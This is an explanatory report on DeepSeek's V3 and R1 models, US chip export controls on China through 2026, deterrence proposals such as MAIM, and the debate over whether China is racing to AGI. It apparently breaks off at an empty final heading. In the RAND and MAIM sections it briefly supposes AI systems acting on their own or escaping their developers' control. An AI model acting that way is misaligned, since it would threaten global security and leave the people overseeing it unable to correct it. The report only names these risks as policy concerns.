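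DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had made for China with full processing speed but a slower link between chips. Its engineers wrote software that sent data between chips while the chips were still calculating, so they rarely sat idle. They also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which is faster and takes less memory.

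R1 is V3 with further training on problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the main experiment, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, a program marked them, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely. Nobody had to write out worked solutions. This experimental version, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of problems from an American school mathematics competition on the first attempt, up from 15.6 per cent before this training. DeepSeek then used a longer process to produce R1, whose answers were easier to read.

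In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. R1 did much worse than o1 on short factual questions, scoring 30.1 per cent against 47. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

The table gives DeepSeek's figures for both models. It published the R1 figures only in a later version of that paper.

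| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, the experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparing training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The H800 was legal to sell to China until Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023, and DeepSeek probably received its H800s before then. It also used A100s for early experiments on a smaller model. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the US began requiring a licence to export them to China in the autumn of 2022.

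DeepSeek may have had many more chips than it used for V3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei repeated a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H20s were still legal to sell to China in January 2025. Any H100s must have been smuggled, because Nvidia had never been allowed to sell them there. Amodei said he could not be certain of the estimate, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

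### What the $5.6 million left out

The $5.576 million cost of V3 alarmed investors. DeepSeek had explained in the V3 report that the figure covered only the official training run, at an assumed rental price, and excluded earlier research and experiments.

It also didn't cover buying the chips. Amodei estimated that 50,000 of them cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $41 million. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Amodei took no position on that claim. If it is true, DeepSeek also benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for.

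The reported computing time is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and reported amount of training data and got about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can check the size of a published model but not how much text its developer trained it on, so the match shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other.

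Comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend is misleading, because it sets the cost of one training run against the budget of a whole company. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that V3 came close to on some tasks, cost "a few $10M's" to train.

### Had scarcity made China more efficient?

Critics of the controls thought DeepSeek had succeeded partly because of them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with limited computing power.

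The V3 report offers some support for this. Software that hides the delay of a slow link helps much more on an H800 than on an H100, whose link is more than twice as fast. But splitting a model into experts and calculating at 8 bits save money on any chip, and developers outside China had their own reasons to want both.

Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause. He thought costs had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He also judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again. By his estimate, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, which made DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

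This conclusion depends largely on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the expected cost of a model like V3 at that older rate would have been about $9 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. Amodei has reasons to prefer the higher rate, since the older estimate left out better hardware and progress has probably sped up, but he gave no measurement to support the higher figure.

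The best evidence against the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek comes from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, months before V3 made the company famous, he said that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. A shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than they would be with more chips.

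Liang's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's account. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than American companies, and that its 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had. If he is right, the controls had not yet affected DeepSeek much, and V3 is poor evidence either that scarcity breeds efficiency or that the controls work.

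V3 shows that the 2022 rule failed to keep China well behind. DeepSeek, using H800 chips that Washington had left legal by mistake, came within about a year of the best American models. V3 is weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because H800s already in China kept working. The gap in 2026 is a fairer test of that rule.

### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei disagreed with the investors who sold Nvidia shares. When training gets cheaper, he argued, companies spend as much as before or more to get a smarter model, rather than buying fewer chips, because smarter models are so valuable. He wrote that American companies were already cutting costs at the usual rate on their own, and that both they and Chinese companies would soon apply any DeepSeek methods they didn't already have to models costing billions of dollars.

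He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. American companies would have those chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they could perhaps make their lead last by using AI to improve AI.

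Amodei thought only well-enforced controls could decide which of these happened. He did not think smuggling undermined this, because smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion, and would find it hard to move a million chips secretly. He also wanted Washington to ban the H20.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in stricter controls because they would hold back DeepSeek, which was giving away something close to what Anthropic sells. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, objected that Amodei's claim of a large American lead relied on Anthropic's unpublished internal tests. Brookings argued that broad controls would cost American companies sales around the world and do little for American leadership.

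The claim that efficiency makes the controls more important also has a problem, because faster efficiency gains shorten China's lag. Suppose China always has a tenth of America's compute and both countries learn of every improvement in method. China can then match any given American model once methods have become ten times more efficient. That takes about four and a half years if efficiency grows 1.68-fold a year, and about 20 months at Amodei's fourfold rate.

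Faster progress in efficiency therefore shortens the delay caused by a given chip shortage, even though the United States stays ahead by the same multiple of compute throughout. Whether a 20-month delay is enough depends on what happens in that time. It might justify almost any sacrifice for someone who expects AI to start improving itself in 2027. For an official worried about Chinese drones, the same sacrifice would bring only a delay of under two years.

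### The "Sputnik moment"

On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and Congress had responded with money for science education and a new space agency. The comparison spread quickly in Washington. Not everyone who reacted to DeepSeek used the word, but most agreed that the country had received a warning. They disagreed about what to do:

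- Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and said cheaper methods could be a good thing for American companies as well.
- David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought had hobbled American developers.
- Chuck Schumer, by now the minority leader, repeated the Sputnik comparison in the Senate. He had been asking for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI since 2024.
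- John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China, asked the White House to consider restricting the H20.
- Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and found ways around the controls, and that this had to end.

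Trump had revoked Biden's order a week before the panic, and Schumer's spending plan was eight months old, so DeepSeek gave them a new argument for policies they already supported. It did more to change the debate about the H20, which was well suited to running reasoning models like R1. Amodei's position, unlike these, required a belief that AGI was near, and he was unusual in saying so.

The comparison with Sputnik is flawed because the Soviet government built Sputnik and kept its rocket designs secret, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that published its methods and models. American companies could use its improvements straight away. The comparison still captured the surprise, which mattered to people planning for a close race. DeepSeek also says it is aiming for AGI.

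### Deterrence by sabotage

If the race is close, neither country can count on a comfortable lead, and each has reason to fear what the other will do to stop it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang had spent years urging Washington to outcompete China, but they now argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would not let the United States build one unopposed.

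They called the alternative "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower will launch a nuclear attack if the other can destroy it in return. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A government sees that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger.
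2. The government therefore has strong reasons to stop the project either way. It could secretly spoil training runs, then attack openly with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres.
3. The rival knows this, so it does not make an open bid for dominance.
4. The same threat restrains the first government.

The strategy also called for keeping advanced AI and chips from terrorists and making more chips in the United States. The CAIS Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, recommended that the Trump administration base its AI plan on the whole strategy.

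The most basic objection is that a government can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. A government may miss a real project or attack a rival over one that doesn't exist. DeepSeek shows how hard detection could be, since the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would together draw about 1.4 megawatts, too little for a satellite to detect. A project that needed millions of chips would be much easier to find, so the strategy works better if Amodei is right that superintelligence requires that many.

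The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. AI development has no such line, because a lab that automates a little more of its research each month never obviously crosses one. A rival that waits for certainty may wait too long. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, also finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

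Escalation becomes more likely if companies protect their data centres well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can resist hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike. A rival government then has to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had anticipated some of this. They wanted governments to agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of them. Inspection would help with detection, and distance would at least reduce deaths. Hardened data centres are a more difficult problem. A government could threaten to strike while its rival was still building one, but that would mean threatening war over a construction site that might have an innocent purpose.

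*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a broader reply, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Governments would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the paper argues that it is better to plan for these threats and make them less dangerous. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a decisive American lead, including Amodei, because China would have time to react before the United States had won. It does not show, however, that deterrence would hold.

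### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND thought it was a mistake to build a strategy around any one of these futures. In a paper from February 2025 they listed five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to have it a decisive advantage
- a broader shift in economic and military power between countries
- people without expertise becoming able to make weapons of mass destruction
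- AI systems that act on their own and threaten global security
- instability, including a race that leads to war.

The race to AGI, as Washington usually imagined it, is mostly about the first of these. Mitre (2025) put the case to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He said such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace and might appear within a few years.

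Mitre and Predd thought AGI was plausible enough to prepare for, but that nobody could predict how quickly it would come or what the world would look like afterwards. In a talk that June, summarised by NSI (2025), Mitre added that progress on one of the problems could make another worse. For example, a crash programme might produce a wonder weapon but also start a war. Publishing a strong model's weights, as DeepSeek did, prevents any one country from monopolising the model, but also makes it available to people who might use it to make weapons.

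Chip controls involve the same kind of trade-off. They may slow a rival seeking a decisive advantage, but also convince it that it is in a race. An official who worries only about the wonder weapon will probably accept that risk. One who gives the other four problems equal weight might still support the controls, but would want to know how Beijing interpreted them.

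## 2025 to early 2026: the Trump administration reopens chip sales to China

Most proposals that followed DeepSeek's success would have kept more American chips out of China. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was letting more in. It still talked about winning a race, but some of its most influential officials defined winning differently.

### The American AI stack

The American AI stack is the package of American chips, cloud services, models and software that the administration wants other countries to buy. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was its main advocate. In his view, the United States leads if most of the world builds on this package. Applied to China, the theory works like this:

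1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips write their software for those chips.
2. Rewriting it for another company's chips is expensive, so most of them stay with Nvidia.
3. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, loses the sales and experience it needs to catch up.
4. Nvidia spends its Chinese revenue on research and stays ahead.

*Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (Miller, 2025) reports that Sacks and his colleagues wanted to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips.

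A former congressman makes the same argument about the rest of the world in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts, and the American industry suffered. He expects chip controls to have the same effect. The satellite rules backfired, however, because foreign companies could build good substitutes. In 2025 Huawei's published plans did not include a chip as capable as Nvidia's H200 until 2028, according to Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls.

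At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing in December 2025, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, McGuire agreed that American technology should dominate the world, but said that had to mean American chips in American clouds running American models. If Alibaba rents out Nvidia chips that run a DeepSeek model, the American chips are helping Chinese companies compete with American clouds and models. Sullivan objected on similar grounds, telling The Verge that China had struggled to build data centres abroad because it could not make enough chips, and that Tencent and Alibaba could now use American ones.

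Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the AI Diffusion Framework, doubted that chip sales would hold Huawei back at all. He said foreign companies had tried for decades to drive out Chinese competitors in other industries, but Beijing had kept its favored firms in business with subsidies and stolen technology. Another speaker, Jessica Brandt, suggested renting chips to China instead of selling them, because Washington could cut off access at any time and renegotiate at every renewal.

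### Why the theory needs AGI to be distant

A chip sold to a Chinese laboratory helps it build a better model within months, while any harm the sale does to Huawei takes years to appear. If AGI is two years away and will give its first owner lasting dominance, the better model matters far more. If AI improves gradually for decades, Huawei's market share may matter more than a model that will soon be out of date.

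Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said openly that they did not expect AGI soon. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people hoping for a leap, Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that the leading models had ended up with similar performance. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

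Both men wrote after the administration had dropped the Framework and decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Their remarks are consistent with those decisions but do not show that doubts about AGI caused them. One disappointing release was also weak evidence about the next decade.

McGuire, who criticised the sales, drew the same connection. He said selling China advanced chips would be logical if AI were not very important strategically, but that this was hard to reconcile with everything else the administration was doing on AI. Horowitz offered a milder defence of the sales, arguing that no single chip is critical if the competition will last a generation.

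Others in the administration disagreed with Sacks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the best chips still had to be kept out of China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Lutnick's estimate implies that Huawei could not yet replace Nvidia, which weakens the case for selling. Yet Lutnick soon said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Jacob Helberg, who had championed a race to AGI, was now at the State Department.

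Officials who might have argued for the old policy were losing influence. According to The Wire China, Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology in April 2025, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had led chip controls under Biden. BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences.

### The H20, from ban to revenue share

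At first the administration tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 limits. In May it abandoned the Framework, five days after Sacks wrote on X that the United States had to scrap the rule to win the AI race. The two decisions were compatible because Sacks wanted to sell freely to friendly countries that took reasonable security precautions, but still said that Washington had to stop smuggling to China.

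In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. In August Trump, who called the chip "obsolete", announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. BIS approved some licences before the government had put the deal into law, so Nvidia could ship some chips without paying.

The payment makes little sense under either theory. If the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands, a 15 per cent share doesn't make it safer. Taking a cut of the price also makes Nvidia less competitive, which is counterproductive if selling the chip weakens Huawei.

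Trade was a more obvious motive. In May the administration had restricted exports of chip-design software after China suspended some sales of rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July when Beijing agreed to resume them. Matt Axelrod, who had enforced export controls under Biden, said the United States had always denied using them for economic leverage. An anonymous Trump official defended the H20 decision by saying that Nvidia now needed a licence to sell the chip, which it had not needed under Biden.

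Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the military justification for the controls a "nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He said China's armed forces would use AI whether or not the H20 was on sale, and that the real issue was competition in consumer and business uses.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published the plan in July 2025 with an introduction signed by Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They wanted American chips, models and applications to become the world's "gold standard". Under the plan, the government would help companies export complete packages to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. This effort later became the American AI Exports Program.

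The plan also recommended stronger enforcement, using location-checking features on advanced chips to detect any that reached hostile countries and involving the intelligence agencies in the search for smugglers. It proposed new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and did not call for ending any existing control. In August, a rule required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to send equipment to their factories in China.

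On paper, this was close to Biden's policy towards China, with a much friendlier policy towards everyone else. But in the same month the administration decided to allow H20 sales to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that getting Chinese developers addicted to American chips seems to contradict the plan's aim of stopping adversaries from using American innovations. It attributes the change to American technology companies' search for new markets.

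### Stargate and the push for power

Both theories of winning require a great deal of computing power in the United States. On 21 January 2025, his first full day in office, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting immediately with $100 billion. The money was to come from companies and investors. In its announcement, OpenAI said it looked forward to developing AGI, whereas Trump talked mostly about jobs and keeping the technology in the country.

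The federal government supported data centre construction mainly with land and permits. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up approvals for large data centres and open federal sites to them, as Biden had tried to do in his last week in office.

Congress went further in late 2026 with a law that shortens environmental reviews and sets a 150-day limit on many legal challenges. The Senate passed it 63 to 32, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centres must pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. At the signing on 3 December, Trump complained that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one.

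Power plants take years to build, so the law will help more in a long race than in a short one, and it will do little if the race is over by 2028.

### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore also the same, at more than three times the main limit in the 2023 rule. Trump still withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company had also asked to sell.

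The decision came after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Rush Doshi, a China specialist who spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, did not believe it was part of a bargain. He said China had already agreed to buy soybeans and sell minerals, and Trump approved the chip weeks later without getting anything in return. Doshi also rejected the argument that the sales would create American jobs. TSMC makes these chips in the same Taiwanese factories that supply American buyers, so each chip sold to China could mean one fewer for an American company.

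BIS published the detailed rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- The seller could ship China and Macau no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
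- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips were subject to a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can collect the tariff. Brookings notes that some commentators consider the arrangement an illegal licence fee. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", which is the basic claim of the stack theory. According to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he later pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

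The limit on how many chips Nvidia could sell to China was generous. If it shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, about ten times the basic allowance for a friendly country such as India under Biden's Framework. McGuire pointed out that the danger comes from gathering very many H200s, since a single one is harmless.

### What China bought

Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told companies to use domestic chips instead of buying the H20. The comparison with a drug was especially offensive in China because Britain had once forced the country to accept opium. A few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

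Doshi thought Beijing was also bargaining. Refusing the H20, which it did not need much, encouraged Nvidia to ask Washington for permission to sell a better chip, and within months Washington had approved the H200. The simpler explanation fits Beijing's treatment of the H200 at least as well, since Beijing let in very few even though Chinese companies could not get a comparable chip at home.

No H200s had arrived by late February 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers had licences. The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington's licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland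 China.

Two people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, roughly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Even if all ten companies with American approval had received that many, the total would be a sixth of the stockpile. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and domestic chips for running their models.

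Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the three months to 25 October, then said that it had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales figure is hard to match with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it comes to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia must have recorded most of those chips as sales in another period or place, or not yet recorded them as sales.

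This experience counts against the stack theory, which assumes that Chinese companies decide which chips to buy. They clearly wanted Nvidia's. By the end of October the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had reached more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government kept most of the chips out and steered demand to domestic suppliers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. Supporters of the theory blame the earlier controls for giving Huawei this opportunity. They may be partly right, but offering to sell American chips was no longer enough to take it away.

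### Congress tries to take control

The executive branch had made almost all the important decisions on chip exports since 2022. Sacks's policy gave members of both parties a reason to write limits into law.

The first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the right to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican close to Trump, sponsored the bill, and its supporters ranged from the left-wing Democrat Elizabeth Warren to Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser. Anthropic had long favoured controls, but Microsoft and Amazon now backed the bill too. Miller explains that chips were scarce and both companies rent out computing power in competition with Chinese firms, so they had commercial reasons to want Nvidia's Chinese customers to wait.

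In 2025, the Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons then proposed the SAFE Chips Act to put the existing limits into law, but Trump approved sales of the H200 to China within days.

Three other bills got further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that the original House version gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution. A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. The later version directly bans some exports.

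| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first choice of advanced chips | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Fixes the limits of late 2025 in law | Not among the bills cleared for the 2026 defence package |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access | Cleared for the defence package, not yet law |
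| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Cleared for the defence package, not yet law |
| Match Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, then applies American law abroad if talks fail | Cleared for the defence package, not yet law |

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last committee chairman who had to consent to the three bills did so on 3 December. Both houses still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

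The bills gained momentum partly from events unrelated to AGI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November over a scandal, and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. Democrats, who had just won majorities in both houses, promised investigations. In The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the sponsors cite the scandal and concerns about Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore company.

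The administration did not endorse the bills, but it no longer simply opposed them. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. That bill's main ban also matches Trump's repeated refusals to let China have Blackwell chips, and would leave the H200 policy largely intact.

Chipmakers objected most to the Chip Security Act. Their trade association called tracking technology untested and possibly unworkable, though Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its chips. The Match Act would allow Washington to coerce allies, an approach Sullivan rejected in 2022. Negotiators softened the bill so that companies such as ASML could still repair restricted machines in China with Washington's permission.

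### Should chip policy depend on how fast AI improves?

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that policymakers should say openly which future they are planning for. In the opening, reprinted in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they identify three disagreements: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower, less even progress, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is really trying to win at the frontier. With two possible answers to each, there are eight possible worlds.

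Chip controls are most valuable if superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". If China can copy each breakthrough within months, the same controls delay it much less. If progress levels off, lost sales and the spread of AI through the economy matter more.

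The two men do not expect anyone to know which scenario is true. They advise governments to plan for the most likely one and then test each policy against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. This test is useful for chip policy because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Washington can relax a ban next year, but it cannot recall 500,000 chips from Chinese data centres. A ban can also do lasting damage if customers switch to Huawei and never return.

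In its February 2026 commentary, Brookings defended Trump with an argument about the speed of AI progress. It said that simply making models larger no longer produced breakthroughs, that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that progress now came from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool. It also said that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. Brookings concluded that, with no superintelligence in sight, strict controls would mostly reduce American companies' sales.

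Brookings applied only half of Sullivan and Feldman's method. It recommended a policy for the future it thought most likely, but didn't consider the policy's consequences if that forecast was wrong. Several critics of the H200 sales also had reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. Horowitz worried about AI in a war over Taiwan within a few years, and Doshi worried that China would use better AI to dominate robotics and manufacturing.

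Later results contradict the claim that progress had levelled off. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. The best score on that index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same rate as since late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 per cent on the foundation's newest set in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the foundation's standard conditions.

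A steady rise on an index does not show that superintelligence is near, and one dramatic result on puzzles could overstate progress elsewhere. Brookings may also have been right that larger models were no longer the main source of improvement. But that gives Washington no obvious reason to worry less about chips, because models that reason for longer and carry out tasks on their own use a lot of computing power each time they run.

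## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

Sullivan and Feldman wanted policymakers to say openly whether they thought China was really trying to win at the frontier. That is hard to answer as it stands, because people who argue about a Chinese race to AGI can mean any of three things:

- The Chinese state has a programme to reach AGI before anyone else.
- Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.
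- China's leaders believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain lasting dominance.

Any of these could be true without the others, but much of the dispute comes from people treating evidence for one as proof of another.

### What the policy documents say

In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed instructions for its AI Plus initiative. They cover the use of AI in research, industry, consumer goods and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer calls the initiative China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and notes that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. AI Plus resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to get Chinese industries online.

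Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues, on the contrary, that Beijing is pursuing frontier research and adoption together because each supports the other. In its account, adoption brings in money and public support, and breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. The AI Plus document calls for "a revolutionary leap in productive forces", in the foundation's translation, as well as scientific foundation models, software agents and companies built around AI.

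That is ambitious, but the Washington think tank can connect it to AGI only by treating large models and agents as "applied AGI". By that standard, almost any government that promotes language models has an AGI policy.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 adds to the confusion because it can mean either AGI in the American sense or simply "general-purpose AI". China's top leaders first used the term in the spring of 2023, when the Politburo called for developing the technology. A few months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting AI built for one task with general AI that can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way" (translated in Chan, 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*).

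Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, concludes that the leaders meant something more ordinary than AGI. The article is slightly less clear, since it also calls general AI "strong AI", a common name for humanlike machine intelligence. But the passage describes a system that combines text, images and speech to handle new tasks, and contains nothing about a race or a machine that surpasses people.

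China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (Transformer's translation). The wording is cautious, especially compared with the plan's language on chips. In his testimony to the House committee on China, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project and says the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls. Beijing has been willing to announce a national mobilisation for chips but has not announced one for AGI.

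Translation matters for Xi Jinping's words too. Jamestown reports that in April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The English closely resembles the term "decisive strategic advantage", but the Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, contains no word for "decisive", and later in the same article Jamestown translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Chan notes that Xi called AI a strategic technology at that session but did not mention AGI.

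### State institutes that do work on AGI

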